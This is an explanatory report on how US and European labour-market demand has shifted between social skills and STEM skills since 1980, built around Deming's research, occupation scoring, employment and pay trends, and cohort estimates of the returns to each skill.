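# Social skills and STEM skills in the labour market: how demand has shifted, and whether technology is the reason

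## What do economists mean by social skills, STEM skills and demand for them?

Labour economists use "social skills" to mean the abilities people use to work with one another, such as coordinating, negotiating, persuading and reading how others react. STEM skills are the technical and mathematical abilities people use in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs, including software jobs. Since about 1980, pay for each kind of skill in the United States, and the number of jobs that call for it, have changed in ways economists did not expect.

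In the 1990s, economists usually explained the rising rewards to education by skill-biased technological change, the idea that computers made skilled people more productive. They therefore expected better computers to keep raising the reward for analytical ability. But after 2000, high-paying jobs as a group barely grew, and a good score on a cognitive test added less to a worker's pay than it had in the 1980s. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the Harvard economist David Deming traced the slowdown in high-skilled employment to STEM jobs. He found that employment kept growing among managers, teachers, nurses and lawyers, who all deal with people for much of the day.

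### Skills, tasks and routine work

A task is a piece of work that a job requires, and a skill is a worker's ability to do it. Persuasiveness, for example, is a skill used in the task of winning over a doubtful client. The distinction makes no difference in the standard model of pay, where output is skill multiplied by hours and a more skilled worker produces more of everything. It matters when two equally able people can be good at different things, or when a machine can do only part of a job.

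Social skills are a type of soft or noncognitive skill, a category that also includes traits such as diligence and self-control. The category has no firm definition, whereas cognitive skills (reasoning, verbal and mathematical ability) are easier to define because tests measure them. In *Dimensions of skill*, a set of MIT lecture slides, David Autor (2026) says that economists typically equate skill with fixed cognitive ability, and writes of the large literature on noncognitive skills, "I still don't know what this means". Deming avoids some of this ambiguity by studying one soft skill, the ability to work with others.

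Most of this research uses a framework that Autor, Levy and Murnane set out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They asked what computers do at work, and concluded that computers do routine tasks, meaning tasks that a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. A long calculation is routine in this sense, even though it demands high cognitive skill from a person, because somebody can write the rules down. Cleaning an office is repetitive, but they class it as nonroutine because programmers in 2003 could not reduce seeing and moving around a cluttered room to a set of rules.

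Economists call computers a substitute for a kind of worker when having more of one makes the other less valuable, and a complement when it makes the other more valuable. Computers are a substitute for bookkeepers because software came to do the calculating and recording that made up much of the job. They are a complement to lawyers, who can improve their research by searching a legal database but still have to write an argument and persuade someone with it. Many jobs include both tasks that computers can take over and tasks that they can't. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

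Autor and colleagues put the argument into a small model, in which output Q depends on routine and nonroutine work:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is the labour that goes into routine tasks, N is the labour that goes into nonroutine tasks, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C are added together, so a firm can replace a routine worker with a computer, which ties the pay for a unit of routine work to the price of the computing that would replace it. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and the total amount of routine work done goes up. Each hour of nonroutine work becomes more productive because it has more routine input to build on. The relative pay for nonroutine work rises by 1/β per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the price of computing (2 per cent if β is one half), so workers who could do either kind of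 task move to the nonroutine kind, and fewer people do routine work.

The model groups problem-solving and complex communication together as nonroutine, so it does not by itself explain why one should pull ahead of the other. Deming suggests that some analytical work is more routine than one would expect from its pay, since programmers and engineers often follow explicit rules, whereas managers and consultants face a less predictable mix of tasks.

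Which tasks count as routine also changes over time. In 2003, Autor and colleagues thought that computers could not be programmed to drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, and machines now do both. Technology also affects work in ways other than automation. In a review of later task models, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes four effects: technology can make workers better at tasks they already do, make capital better at tasks it already does, shift tasks from workers to capital, or create new tasks. Each affects demand for labour differently.

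### How economists see demand

Nobody observes demand for a skill directly. Economists infer it from employment, from pay and from what employers ask for.

Employment is the simplest measure of demand, and the census and the American Community Survey give each occupation's share of all workers. For pay, researchers can follow an occupation's average wage or estimate the return to a skill, which is the percentage rise in pay associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a worker's measured skill. Job advertisements also show which skills employers ask for within an occupation. Deming and Kahn (2018) sorted the keywords in job postings into ten skills, including cognitive skills, social skills, management and finance, and tested whether these skills go with higher pay even within a narrowly defined occupation. Advertisements can also reveal upskilling, a rise in the skills or credentials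 that employers ask for in the same occupation. However, employers can easily add requirements to an advertisement, and the people they hire may not meet them.

Employment in social jobs can grow even when employers' demand for social skills has not changed. If many more sociable people start looking for work, for example, employers can fill more social jobs at lower wages, so employment in those jobs rises while their pay falls relative to other jobs. If demand grows instead, employers compete for sociable workers, and employment and relative pay rise together. A rise in both therefore suggests that demand has grown, though supply may also have grown by a smaller amount.

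The same reasoning yields a number. Autor and colleagues apply it to graduates, using a standard formula that amounts to this:

growth in relative demand = growth in relative employment + σ × growth in relative pay

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with another when relative pay changes. Using the consensus value of 1.4, they find that US demand for college-educated workers relative to others grew by 3.9 log points (about 4 per cent) a year between 1970 and 1998. Setting σ to zero counts only the growth in relative employment and gives 3.3 log points. The remaining 0.6 is the part of the shift that shows up only in pay.

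Pay is also evidence against a common explanation for slow growth in technical jobs, which is that employers want more technical workers but cannot find them. Such a shortage should push wages up quickly, but Deming finds that wages grew slowly in jobs with a lot of mathematics and little social contact.

An occupation's average wage can rise simply because abler people have entered it, so pay trends are more convincing evidence of demand when researchers also have data on the workers. Evidence that demand has shifted is also not evidence of what caused the shift, which could be computers, trade, or an ageing population that needs more nurses.

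### Scoring occupations

Researchers have to decide which jobs are social before they can measure whether those jobs have grown. Most rely on O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation requires, which began in 1998. Its entries describe jobs, not the people who hold them, even when an item has "skill" in its name.

Deming builds three scores from it. The wording of the items comes from *Appendix materials for "The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market"* (Deming 2017).

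| Score | O*NET items that Deming averages |
|---|---|
| Social skill | Coordination (adjusting one's actions to those of others); negotiation (bringing people together to reconcile differences); persuasion (getting others to approach things differently); social perceptiveness (noticing others' reactions and understanding them) |
| Mathematics | Mathematical reasoning ability; knowledge of mathematics; use of mathematics to solve problems |
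| Routineness | How automated the job is; how important it is to repeat the same physical or mental activities over and over |

Respondents mark nearly all of these items from 1 to 7, but the scale has no natural unit, so a job that scores 6 for negotiation does not necessarily require twice as much of it as a job that scores 3. Deming therefore converts each occupation's average into a rank within the 1980 workforce. An occupation at the 70th percentile for social skill requires more of it than the jobs that 70 per cent of workers held in 1980. The average worker in 1980 is at 50, and later changes are measured relative to that year.

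Deming measures helping and personal care separately from social skills, in a "service" category, so a job that mostly involves looking after others can still score modestly on negotiation and persuasion. He also tries broader measures of social skills, based on communicating with people and building teams, and finds that they are related to an occupation's pay in much the same way.

The most serious weakness is that the scores are fixed. Deming applies the 1998 scores to every year from 1980 to 2012, so any rise in the average comes entirely from people moving between occupations. If bank tellers now count less cash and advise more customers than they did in 1980, the method misses it. Older evidence suggests that such changes are large. Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, and estimated that almost 40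 per cent of computers' contribution to rising demand for graduates since 1980 came from tasks changing within occupations. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) used the text of job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 and found a larger shift from routine to analytic and interactive tasks than earlier research had, with a substantial part of it occurring within job titles. Fixed scores therefore probably understate how much work has changed. Deming reports similar results with later editions of O*NET and with the 1977 dictionary, which gives some support to his ranking of occupations but does not measure changes within them.

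The routineness score doesn't match what Autor and colleagues meant by routine. They called work routine if a programmer could write down its rules, whereas the score uses an O*NET question about repetition. Taxi drivers, bus drivers, refuse collectors and computer scientists all come out as much more routine on Deming's measure than on the earlier one built from the older dictionary. Routineness and social skill are also strongly negatively correlated across occupations (−0.68). Much of the evidence that routine work has declined is therefore also evidence that work requiring social skills has grown, and it is hard to say whether employers were responding to routineness or to social skill.

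### Scoring people

Researchers can estimate how pay depends on workers' social skills only if somebody has measured those skills, and the data on them are more limited. Psychologists do have tests of social skills. One asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and in experiments, groups whose members do well on it perform better, even after allowing for the members' average intelligence. But no large survey that follows adults through their working lives has used such a test.

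Deming uses two surveys that come close to what he needs. The NLSY79 follows Americans who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979, and the NLSY97 follows a later group who were 12 to 16 in 1997. Both include a good measure of cognitive skill, the Armed Forces Qualifying Test. He measures social skill in the older survey by giving equal weight to four answers: how shy or outgoing respondents considered themselves in 1981, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school, and whether they played a school sport. He then rescales the result so that one unit equals one standard deviation.

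These signs are indirect, since an outgoing person may negotiate badly, and joining a team may depend on health, family income or what the school offers. The composite seems to capture something separate from intelligence, since its correlation with the test score is only about 0.26. Its correlation with Deming's noncognitive measure, which covers self-esteem and people's sense of control over their lives, is 0.20. Deming argues that a poor proxy would lead him to understate the importance of social skills, and random error in a measure usually has that effect within a single survey.

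Comparing the two surveys is riskier because they measure social skills with different questions. The NLSY97 has only two personality items on extroversion and no questions on clubs or sports, so Deming drops clubs and sports from the older survey too. The comparison over time therefore rests on two self-ratings in each survey. If the newer pair measures social skills more accurately, the estimated return to those skills will be higher even if employers value them the same as before.

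### STEM jobs and mathematical jobs

Because no survey item measures STEM skill directly, researchers use a list of occupations, a score for mathematics or a general test result, and the choice affects what they find. Deming's list of STEM occupations is broad, and includes architects, drafters, pilots and air traffic controllers as well as engineers, programmers, scientists, statisticians and actuaries.

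His other grouping ignores job titles. He splits all occupations at the median for mathematics and again at the median for social skill, which gives four groups. Many STEM jobs fall into the group that is high in mathematics and low in social skill, but those that also require a good deal of coordination or persuasion fall into the group that is high in both. About half of the 1980 workforce was above the median for mathematics, so the high-mathematics groups must also contain many people whose work nobody would call STEM, and a bookkeeper could easily be one of them. Mathematical jobs with little social contact can therefore decline while some kinds of STEM work grow, and a revival of software hiring would not by itself reverse that decline.

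## Have jobs and pay moved towards social work and away from mathematical work?

Between 1980 and 2012, American workers moved into jobs that need social skill and out of mathematical jobs that need little of it, but they did not move away from mathematical work as a whole. Deming used census data to track the employment shares of four groups of occupations, sorted by whether they are high or low in mathematics and in social skill.

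### The four groups of jobs, 1980 to 2012

Jobs high in both mathematics and social skill gained about 7.2 percentage points of employment share over the period. Jobs high in social skill but low in mathematics gained another 4.6 points, so jobs high in social skill gained 11.8 points in total. Jobs high in mathematics but low in social skill lost about 3.3 points. Because the four shares add up to 100%, jobs low in both must have lost about 8.5 points.

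Most of the growth in social work was therefore matched by a decline in jobs that needed little of either skill. Mathematical jobs as a whole also became more common, with the two mathematical groups together gaining about 3.9 points.

Deming gets much the same result when he divides the groups at cut-offs other than the median. Social jobs also still grow strongly when he leaves out managers, health care workers and teachers, the occupations that did most to drive the trend. The exact size of the shift is less certain. In a 2016 draft of the same study, he put the gain in social jobs at nearly 10 points and the loss in mathematical, less social jobs at about 3.

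The US-based Pew Research Center's *Employment is rising most rapidly in jobs most in need of social…* (2020) sorts jobs differently, rating occupations by how important each type of skill is to them, and compares employment in 1980 and 2018. Employment rose by 111 per cent in the jobs where social skills matter most and by 92 per cent in the jobs where analytical skills matter most, against 58 per cent for all jobs. These growth rates imply that the social group's share of employment rose from about 31 per cent to 42 per cent, a gain close to Deming's. The share of the analytical group, which includes physicists, engineers and software developers, rose from about a fifth to about a quarter.

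Analytical jobs do better in Pew's figures than mathematical jobs do in Deming's partly because Pew's groups overlap. A job that ranks high for one of these skills tends to rank high for the others, so a job that needs two of them adds its growth to both totals. Deming's four groups divide mathematical jobs by how much social skill they need, which separates the ones that grew from the ones that shrank.

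### Pay and the shortage explanation

Pay moved in the same direction as employment. Between 1980 and 2012, median hourly pay rose by about 26 per cent after inflation in jobs that required a lot of both mathematics and social skill, and by only 5.9 per cent in jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social skill.

Deming uses the 5.9 per cent pay growth in these jobs as evidence against a shortage of technical workers. Firms that cannot find engineers can offer more money to hire them from rivals, who then have to raise pay to keep their staff, and the higher pay attracts more people into engineering. Over three decades, a general shortage should have pushed pay in these jobs well ahead of pay elsewhere. It grew far more slowly than pay in jobs that combined mathematics with social skill, which suggests that demand was weak.

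This evidence is about averages, and employers could still have been short of particular kinds of technical worker. Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, explain the apparent shortage by how quickly technology introduces new skills and makes old ones obsolete. They find that the return to an applied STEM degree is high at first but falls by more than half in the first decade. An employer might therefore struggle for years to find people with the newest skills while the average pay of technical workers hardly rises.

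Growth in pay and employment also differed between types of social job, which the averages do not show. *Identifying the Multiple Skills in SBTC* (2019; SBTC stands for skill-biased technological change) splits Deming's social jobs according to whether they rely on leadership or on cooperation. Pay and employment both rose significantly in jobs that rely heavily on leadership, while in jobs that rely heavily on cooperation, the growth was in employment. The case that demand grew is therefore stronger for leadership jobs, since cooperative jobs could have grown partly because more people were willing to do them at the going wage.

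### The slowdown after 2000

The shift towards social work was much faster before 2000 than after. Deming sets the average social-skill rank of the jobs people held at 50 for 1980. By 2012 it had risen 24 per cent, to about 62. The increase after 2000 was only about 2 per cent, so roughly eleven of the twelve points came in the 1980s and 1990s.

The same measure for mathematical tasks rose by about 11 per cent over the whole period, but it stopped growing around 2000 and then declined modestly. That decline is the main reason social tasks kept gaining on mathematical tasks after 2000. Although the average for social tasks was flat in those years, Deming finds that growth in jobs high in both social and mathematical skills sped up after 2000, once he controls for workers' sex, education and industry.

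The STEM share of employment rose by 1.33 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, then fell by 0.12 points between 2000 and 2012. The fall was small, equal to about one worker in every 800. The bigger change was that growth stopped. At its earlier pace, the STEM share would have risen by about 0.8 points by 2012. All other managerial, professional and technical occupations gained 2.87 points between 2000 and 2012, compared with 1.99 in the 1990s.

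Starting in 2000 probably makes the slowdown look worse, because the dot-com boom was then at its height. US investment in software and information-processing equipment reached nearly 4.5 per cent of GDP that year before falling steeply. But the end of the boom cannot explain the whole slowdown, because computing jobs are at the top of Deming's ranking of STEM occupations for 2000 to 2012, and engineers and drafters are at the bottom. The economists Beaudry, Green and Sand attribute the wider slowdown in demand for cognitive skill to the computer industry's move from adoption to maturity.

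Over Deming's full period, 1980 to 2012, the STEM share of jobs rose by about 1.2 points, the net of a 1.33-point gain and a 0.12-point loss. But the share of jobs high in mathematics and low in social skill fell by 3.3 points. The two categories overlap, so either some of the losses came from mathematical jobs outside STEM, or growth in STEM jobs that also need social skill outweighed losses in those that don't.

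*The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016* also measures changes within occupations, which Deming's fixed scores miss, and finds a similar but somewhat earlier turning point. Between 1959 and 1983, workers moved into occupations that rely on abstract reasoning and into those that rely on social skill. Between 1995 and 2017, they moved only into the social ones. Within occupations, the use of social skill grew and the use of routine skill fell, while the use of abstract skill rose in the earlier period and fell in the later one. These changes were often far larger than those from workers moving between occupations. The slowdown in analytical work is therefore unlikely to result from Deming's use of fixed scores.

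### The STEM rebound after 2010

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, find that the STEM decline has reversed. They calculate that STEM jobs grew from 6.5 per cent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024, with particularly fast growth after 2017. About 60 per cent of the growth was in computer occupations such as software development, and the rest was in a wide range of science and engineering jobs.

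The gain of about 3.5 points in 14 years averages a quarter of a point a year, nearly four times the pace of the 1980s and 1990s. By 2023, spending on software and information-processing equipment had also recovered to above 4 per cent of GDP, and private spending on research and development had reached a record of nearly 2.9 per cent.

The two studies are consistent. Deming's 2017 figures end with surveys from 2011 to 2013, so the two periods overlap by only about two years, and the later study also dates the decline to the first decade of the 2000s. Both use the census and the American Community Survey, and both adjust occupation codes to be consistent over time. The later study covers only workers aged 18 to 64 and extends to April 2024 by adding monthly data from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official employment figures. These small differences in coverage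 could shift the STEM share slightly, but they are very unlikely to explain a rise of more than half.

The rebound is a rise in employment in jobs with STEM titles, whatever mix of skills they require. It shows that STEM employment is not in decline, but it does not show whether mathematical jobs with little social contact have recovered. There is some sign that the growth was in jobs that mix technical and social skills. Deming and colleagues find that the rapid growth in management and business employment was concentrated in occupations such as science and engineering managers and management analysts, which require both technical knowledge and the ability to deal with people.

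The share of jobs counted as STEM also depends heavily on which occupations are included. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment in STEM occupations* (2025), counts 10.8 million STEM jobs out of 170.0 million in 2024, or about 6.3 per cent. Its list covers computing, mathematics, engineering, architecture and the life and physical sciences, along with managers, university teachers and technical sales staff in those fields. The National Science Board (2026), which advises the US government on science, counts 9.6 million workers in science and engineering occupations in 2023, or 6.8 per cent of the workers it covers. It counts another 13.2 million in related occupations and 13.1 million in "middle-skill" STEM work, and including them raises the share to about 25 per cent.

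These levels are not comparable because they are based on different lists of occupations. Someone who compared Deming and colleagues' 6.5 per cent for 2010 with the bureau's 6.3 per cent for 2024 would wrongly conclude that STEM's share of employment had barely changed. Trends are reliable only when the list stays the same.

### Social jobs since 2012

Deming and colleagues find that social jobs as a whole kept growing after Deming's original data ended, with gains in management, business, education and health care. The United States had four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, and 3.5 million more people in business and financial jobs. Some of this increase is relabelling, since an employer can call an office supervisor a manager without changing much about the job.

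The growth was less widespread than before, however. Between 1980 and 2012, Deming found that social jobs grew at all levels of pay. More recently, some large, low-paid occupations that involve constant contact with people have stopped growing or shrunk:

- Retail sales, which Pew lists among the jobs where social skills matter most, fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of employment between 2013 and 2023. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 while the economy as a whole added more than 19 million jobs.
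- Jobs in food service and in personal care, such as barbers and fitness instructors, grew quickly in the 2000s but stalled in the early 2010s. They fell sharply in the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. Health support, which includes home health aides, was the exception among service jobs.

Deming and colleagues attribute the retail losses largely to online shopping, and the stall in service jobs to rising wages at the bottom of the labour market. Both cases show that employment in jobs requiring a lot of social contact can still shrink or stop growing.

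There is less evidence on pay after 2012, because Deming's comparison of pay across the four groups stops that year and the later study mainly follows employment. The pay of graduates relative to other workers gives a rough indication, because most management and professional jobs require a degree. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, finds that the college wage premium rose until 2015 and has been flat since. Employment in professional jobs was still rising, so the flat premium could mean that the supply of graduates was keeping up with demand. The evidence for rising demand for social skills is therefore stronger up to 2012 than after it.

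### The latest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks current employment with two surveys. In one, households report what work people do, and in the other, employers report how many people they have in each occupation. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed. *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* gives figures from the employer survey and compares them with the Bureau's figures for a year earlier.

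| Occupational group | Share of jobs, May 2024 (%) | Share of jobs, May 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Business and financial operations | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Health care practitioners and technical | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Health care support | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Sales | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4 | 3.4 |

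Most of the changes are a tenth of a point, which could be due to rounding. Only the rise in health care support and the fall in office work are large enough to mean much. The top five groups in the table all involve some dealing with people, and each gained a little.

Computing, the main source of the STEM rebound, has kept the share of employment it gained in the 2010s, but that share is no longer rising quickly. In the household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.50 million people in computer and mathematical occupations in 2023, 6.39 million in 2024 and 6.71 million in 2025. That was 4.0 per cent of all employment in 2023 and 2024, and 4.1 per cent in 2025. Falling demand for IT skills since 2022 may be part of the reason for the slowdown.

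Figures from the two surveys should not be mixed. Managers, for example, made up 12.8 per cent of employment in the household survey in 2025 but 7.2 per cent of jobs in the employer survey. The household survey includes people who run their own businesses and relies on people's own descriptions of their work.

The most recent numbers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, compare the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Total employment fell by about 700,000, to 163.0 million, while employment in management, professional and related occupations rose by about 800,000. That group's share of employment rose from 43.2 to 43.9 per cent. High-skilled work is therefore still expanding, but the group includes nurses, teachers and managers as well as programmers and engineers, so we can't tell from these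 numbers whether social or mathematical work is growing faster.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both social and mathematical work to grow. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment rises by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7.3 per cent and community and social service jobs by 7.4 per cent. Health care practitioner jobs grow by 8.0 per cent and health care support jobs by 13.3 per cent, largely because the population is ageing, but sales jobs shrink by 1.4 per cent. The projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, which the bureau says may prove wrong because of AI.

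Deming's claim that social jobs have grown has held up over more than four decades, although much of the growth came before 2000 and retail's share of employment has since fallen. The claim that STEM employment is declining was accurate for roughly the decade after 2000. His narrower finding, that mathematical jobs with little social contact shrank as a share of employment, is well supported up to 2012. The rebound in jobs with STEM titles doesn't show whether that finding has held since.

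## Do workers with better social skills earn more than they used to?

Young American workers with good social skills had a larger pay advantage over their peers in the late 2000s than similar workers had around 1990. The increase was small, and a good cognitive test score was still worth about four times as much as good social skills. The finding comes from surveys that record each worker's test score and personality, so researchers can compare workers of similar ability, which they can't do with data on occupations.

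### Two cohorts at the same age

Deming compares members of the NLSY79 and the NLSY97 at ages 25 to 33. The older cohort reached those ages mostly in the late 1980s and 1990s, and the younger one between 2004 and 2012. Because the reward for a skill can change as a career goes on, he needs both groups to be the same age. In simplified form, he estimates:

log wage = β × skill + γ × (skill × NLSY97) + controls

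NLSY97 equals 1 for people in the younger survey and 0 for everyone else. β is the return to a skill in the older cohort, γ is the change between cohorts, and β + γ is the return in the younger cohort. The equation includes cognitive skill, social skill and the product of the two, and it controls for race, sex, age, year, region and whether people live in a city. The wage data consist of about 78,000 yearly reports from nearly 15,000 people. Deming also runs the same equation with full-time employment as the outcome.

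| Difference associated with one more standard deviation of skill | NLSY79 | NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage, cognitive skill | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| Hourly wage, social skill | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Chance of full-time work, cognitive skill | 6.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Chance of full-time work, social skill | 0.7 points | 3.0 points |

For someone in the younger cohort earning $20 an hour, an extra standard deviation of social skill goes with about 74 cents more an hour, and an extra standard deviation of cognitive skill with about $3 more. The return to social skill nearly doubled between the older cohort and the younger one, but it started very low, at a tenth of the return to cognitive skill.

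Some of the remaining gap probably comes from measurement. The cognitive test is a long exam, while the social measure in this comparison is two self-ratings. When Deming adds high-school clubs and sports to the measure and includes older workers, the return to social skill, holding cognitive skill constant, is 5.5 per cent in the NLSY79 alone.

The increase in the wage return is also imprecise, at 1.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.8, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no increase to one of about 3.3 points. The estimate is similar when Deming controls for years of education and for noncognitive skills such as conscientiousness: the return then rises from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent. The increase in the link with full-time work is much clearer statistically. About 85 per cent of the sample worked full-time, so 3 points is a substantial difference.

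The wage figures cover only people in full-time work, and social skills may increasingly affect who has a full-time job. If so, people in the younger cohort who work full-time despite weak social skills probably have other strengths that raise their pay, which would hide part of the wage penalty for weak social skills. Deming therefore argues that, under reasonable assumptions, his estimates are a lower bound on the change in the wage return to social skills. The entry of more women into work doesn't seem to explain the results, since the differences between cohorts are slightly larger among men.

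Deming also follows the same people as they change jobs. In the older cohort, workers who moved to an occupation ten percentiles higher in social skill gained nothing on average, while in the younger cohort they gained about 2.1 per cent. The gain from moving to a more mathematical occupation fell from about 1.7 to 0.8 per cent. Deming compares each worker with their own earlier pay, so fixed traits such as intelligence can't account for the gain. But people choose when to move, so a better offer may prompt both the move and the raise. Older members of the NLSY79 also gained more from such moves than younger ones did, and it isn't possible to tell from the survey whether the reward grew over time or is always larger later in a career.

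### Which workers gained

Two other studies use the same surveys but look mainly at men. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) covers men aged 23 to 33 and finds that the return to social skill rose from 1.8 to 4.4 per cent, while the return to cognitive skill fell from 15.4 to 8.6 per cent. *Recessions and the Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Social Skills* (Frisvold and Kim, 2024) covers men aged 18 to 37 and finds a rise from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent for social skill and a fall from 17.0 to 7.7 per cent for cognitive skill. Because these are largely the same people answering the same questions, the studies are a check on Deming's choices about samples and controls, not independent evidence. They do suggest that his fourfold gap depends on the sample, since cognitive skill paid only about twice as much as social skill among younger-cohort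 men.

Kim and Kwon then split the men by education. The return to cognitive skill fell at every level of education, but most of the increase in the return to social skill went to college-educated men. Graduates with good social skills also became more likely to work in occupations that need those skills, and the pay gain from moving into such occupations grew. This would widen the pay gap between graduates and others, and between sociable graduates and less sociable ones.

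Workers with less education may also have benefited through a better chance of full-time work. Deming finds that social skill raises this chance more for people with low test scores. His estimates imply that, in the younger cohort, an extra standard deviation of social skill adds about 4 percentage points for someone whose cognitive score is one standard deviation below average, and under 2 points for someone one standard deviation above. Kim and Kwon's finding about graduates concerns wages, so it is compatible with this result.

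### Earlier American studies and the European evidence

Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, found the fall in the wage return to cognitive skill before Deming did, by comparing the wages of workers in their late twenties in the same two surveys. They also used SAT scores as a second measure of ability to try to rule out noise in the test as the cause. The size of the fall depends on the controls. Deming's estimate of the return drops by about a quarter, from 20.3 to 15.1 per cent, but by almost half, from 12.9 to 6.8 per cent, when he compares workers with the same years of education.

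Weinberger (2014), in *The Increasing Complementarity between Cognitive and Social Skills*, used different data. She compared young white men who were high-school seniors in 1972 with others who were seniors in 1992, seven years after each group left school. Men with both cognitive and social skills increasingly earned more than the separate returns to each would predict. But the return to a good mathematics score also rose between her two groups, the opposite of what the NLSY comparison shows. Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, suggest that differences in the samples and tests may explain the conflict. Timing may also matter, because Weinberger's second group was observed in 1999, just before growth in mathematical work stalled, and the NLSY97 cohort was observed afterwards.

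European studies can be more persuasive on social skills because some countries have tested large numbers of young people consistently. *The Rising Return to Non-Cognitive Skill* (Edin and co-authors, 2022) uses the records of Swedish conscripts. According to the summary of its results in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.* (Lochner, Park and Shin, 2025), the return to teamwork and leadership skills rose, while the return to cognitive skill was stable or fell modestly. The return to cognitive skill therefore changed much less in Sweden than in the United States, which suggests that the reward for social skill can rise without a collapse in the reward for cognitive skill.

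*Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) follows half a million men in Finland from 2001 to 2015. The value of cognitive skills fell over this period, while the value of noncognitive skills rose. Extraversion accounts for the rise and the return to conscientiousness was stable, so this was not a general increase in the reward for good character. The gains from extraversion were largest for lower earners and men on the margin of employment, which fits Deming's employment results better than Kim and Kwon's finding about graduates. The *Journal of Labor Economics* has accepted the study, according to *Extroversion has become more valued in the labour market*, published by VATT, the Finnish institute where Izadi works.

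The Finnish data also suggest that demand for sociable workers grew faster than supply. Researchers report on VoxEU, an economics site, that conscripts born in 1976 scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher for sociability, self-confidence and leadership motivation than those born in 1962. The premium for being sociable rose despite this growing supply. Cognitive scores rose by a similar amount, so extra supply could partly explain why the return to cognitive skills fell.

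The German evidence covers more recent workers but is less secure. *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts* (Navarini, 2026) compares the first-job wages of Germans born between 1987 and 1995 with those of Germans born between 1996 and 2003. It measures skills at age 17 from more than 150 questionnaire and test items, and separates social skill from diligence. For each skill, it estimates a direct return, which is what the skill adds to pay when later education is held fixed, and a total return, which also includes any extra pay that comes from the skill leading to more education.

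| Return to one more standard deviation of skill in Navarini's data | Born 1987–1995 | Born 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill, direct | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Social skill, total | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Cognitive skill, direct | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Cognitive skill, total | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| Diligence, direct | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Diligence, total | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The direct return to social skill rose by about 6 points, while cognitive returns barely changed. The rise was about as large for people with low cognitive skills as for those with high ones, so the German figures don't show the concentration among graduates that Kim and Kwon find. The total return to diligence fell by almost 5 points, mainly because the gap in higher education entry between diligent teenagers and others narrowed. Among people with low cognitive skills, it fell by about 10 points. Navarini finds that diligent people tend to enter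 routine occupations, which have been shrinking in Germany. Studies that combine all noncognitive skills in one score can be misleading, because the return to one skill can rise while the return to another falls.

The German increase depends heavily on Navarini's statistical model. In ordinary regressions on about 2,200 workers, the return to social skill rises by 1 to 4 points, and none of these increases is statistically significant. The clear increase appears only in the full model, which adds hidden "types" of people to stand for abilities that the survey doesn't measure. Standard statistical criteria favour three types, but Navarini uses two because the estimates are more stable. In a simplified version of the wage equation, adding a third type changes the younger cohort's return to social skill from 5.1 to −6.8 per cent for the reference group. He reports that his main results hold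 under other ways of modelling hidden ability, but the estimate of 6 points, which covers only starting pay, is much less certain than its standard error implies.

### What the personality questions measure

The main weakness of the American comparison is that the two surveys measured sociability with different questions. Lochner and colleagues set out why this matters. In simplified notation, a regression of adult pay on a skill measured in youth gives:

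estimated return = (μ / τ) × D × R

μ is what employers pay for the skill, the quantity of interest. τ is how strongly the survey answers respond to a person's true skill. D is above 1 if people who start with more of the skill also gain more of it later, and below 1 if the others catch up. R is reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real skill and not noise. If τ, D or R differs between the two cohorts, the estimated return can change even though employers pay exactly the same for the skill. Deming rescales both measures to have a standard deviation of one, but Lochner and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the bias.

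A rough calculation suggests that better questions could explain the increase in the wage return more easily than the increase in the employment estimate. Once the answers are rescaled, and if everything else is equal, the estimated return is proportional to the square root of reliability. For the wage return to go from 2.0 to 3.7 per cent with no change in what employers pay, the newer questions would have to be about 3.4 times as reliable as the older ones. That is a big difference but a possible one, since one of the older questions relies on people's memories of being six. For the employment estimate to go from 0.7 to 3.0 points, the newer questions would have to be about 18 times as reliable, so even if they were perfect, the older answers would have to be about 95 per cent noise. Even with the older estimate at the top of its margin of error, about 1.1 points, the newer questions would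 have to be seven times as reliable.

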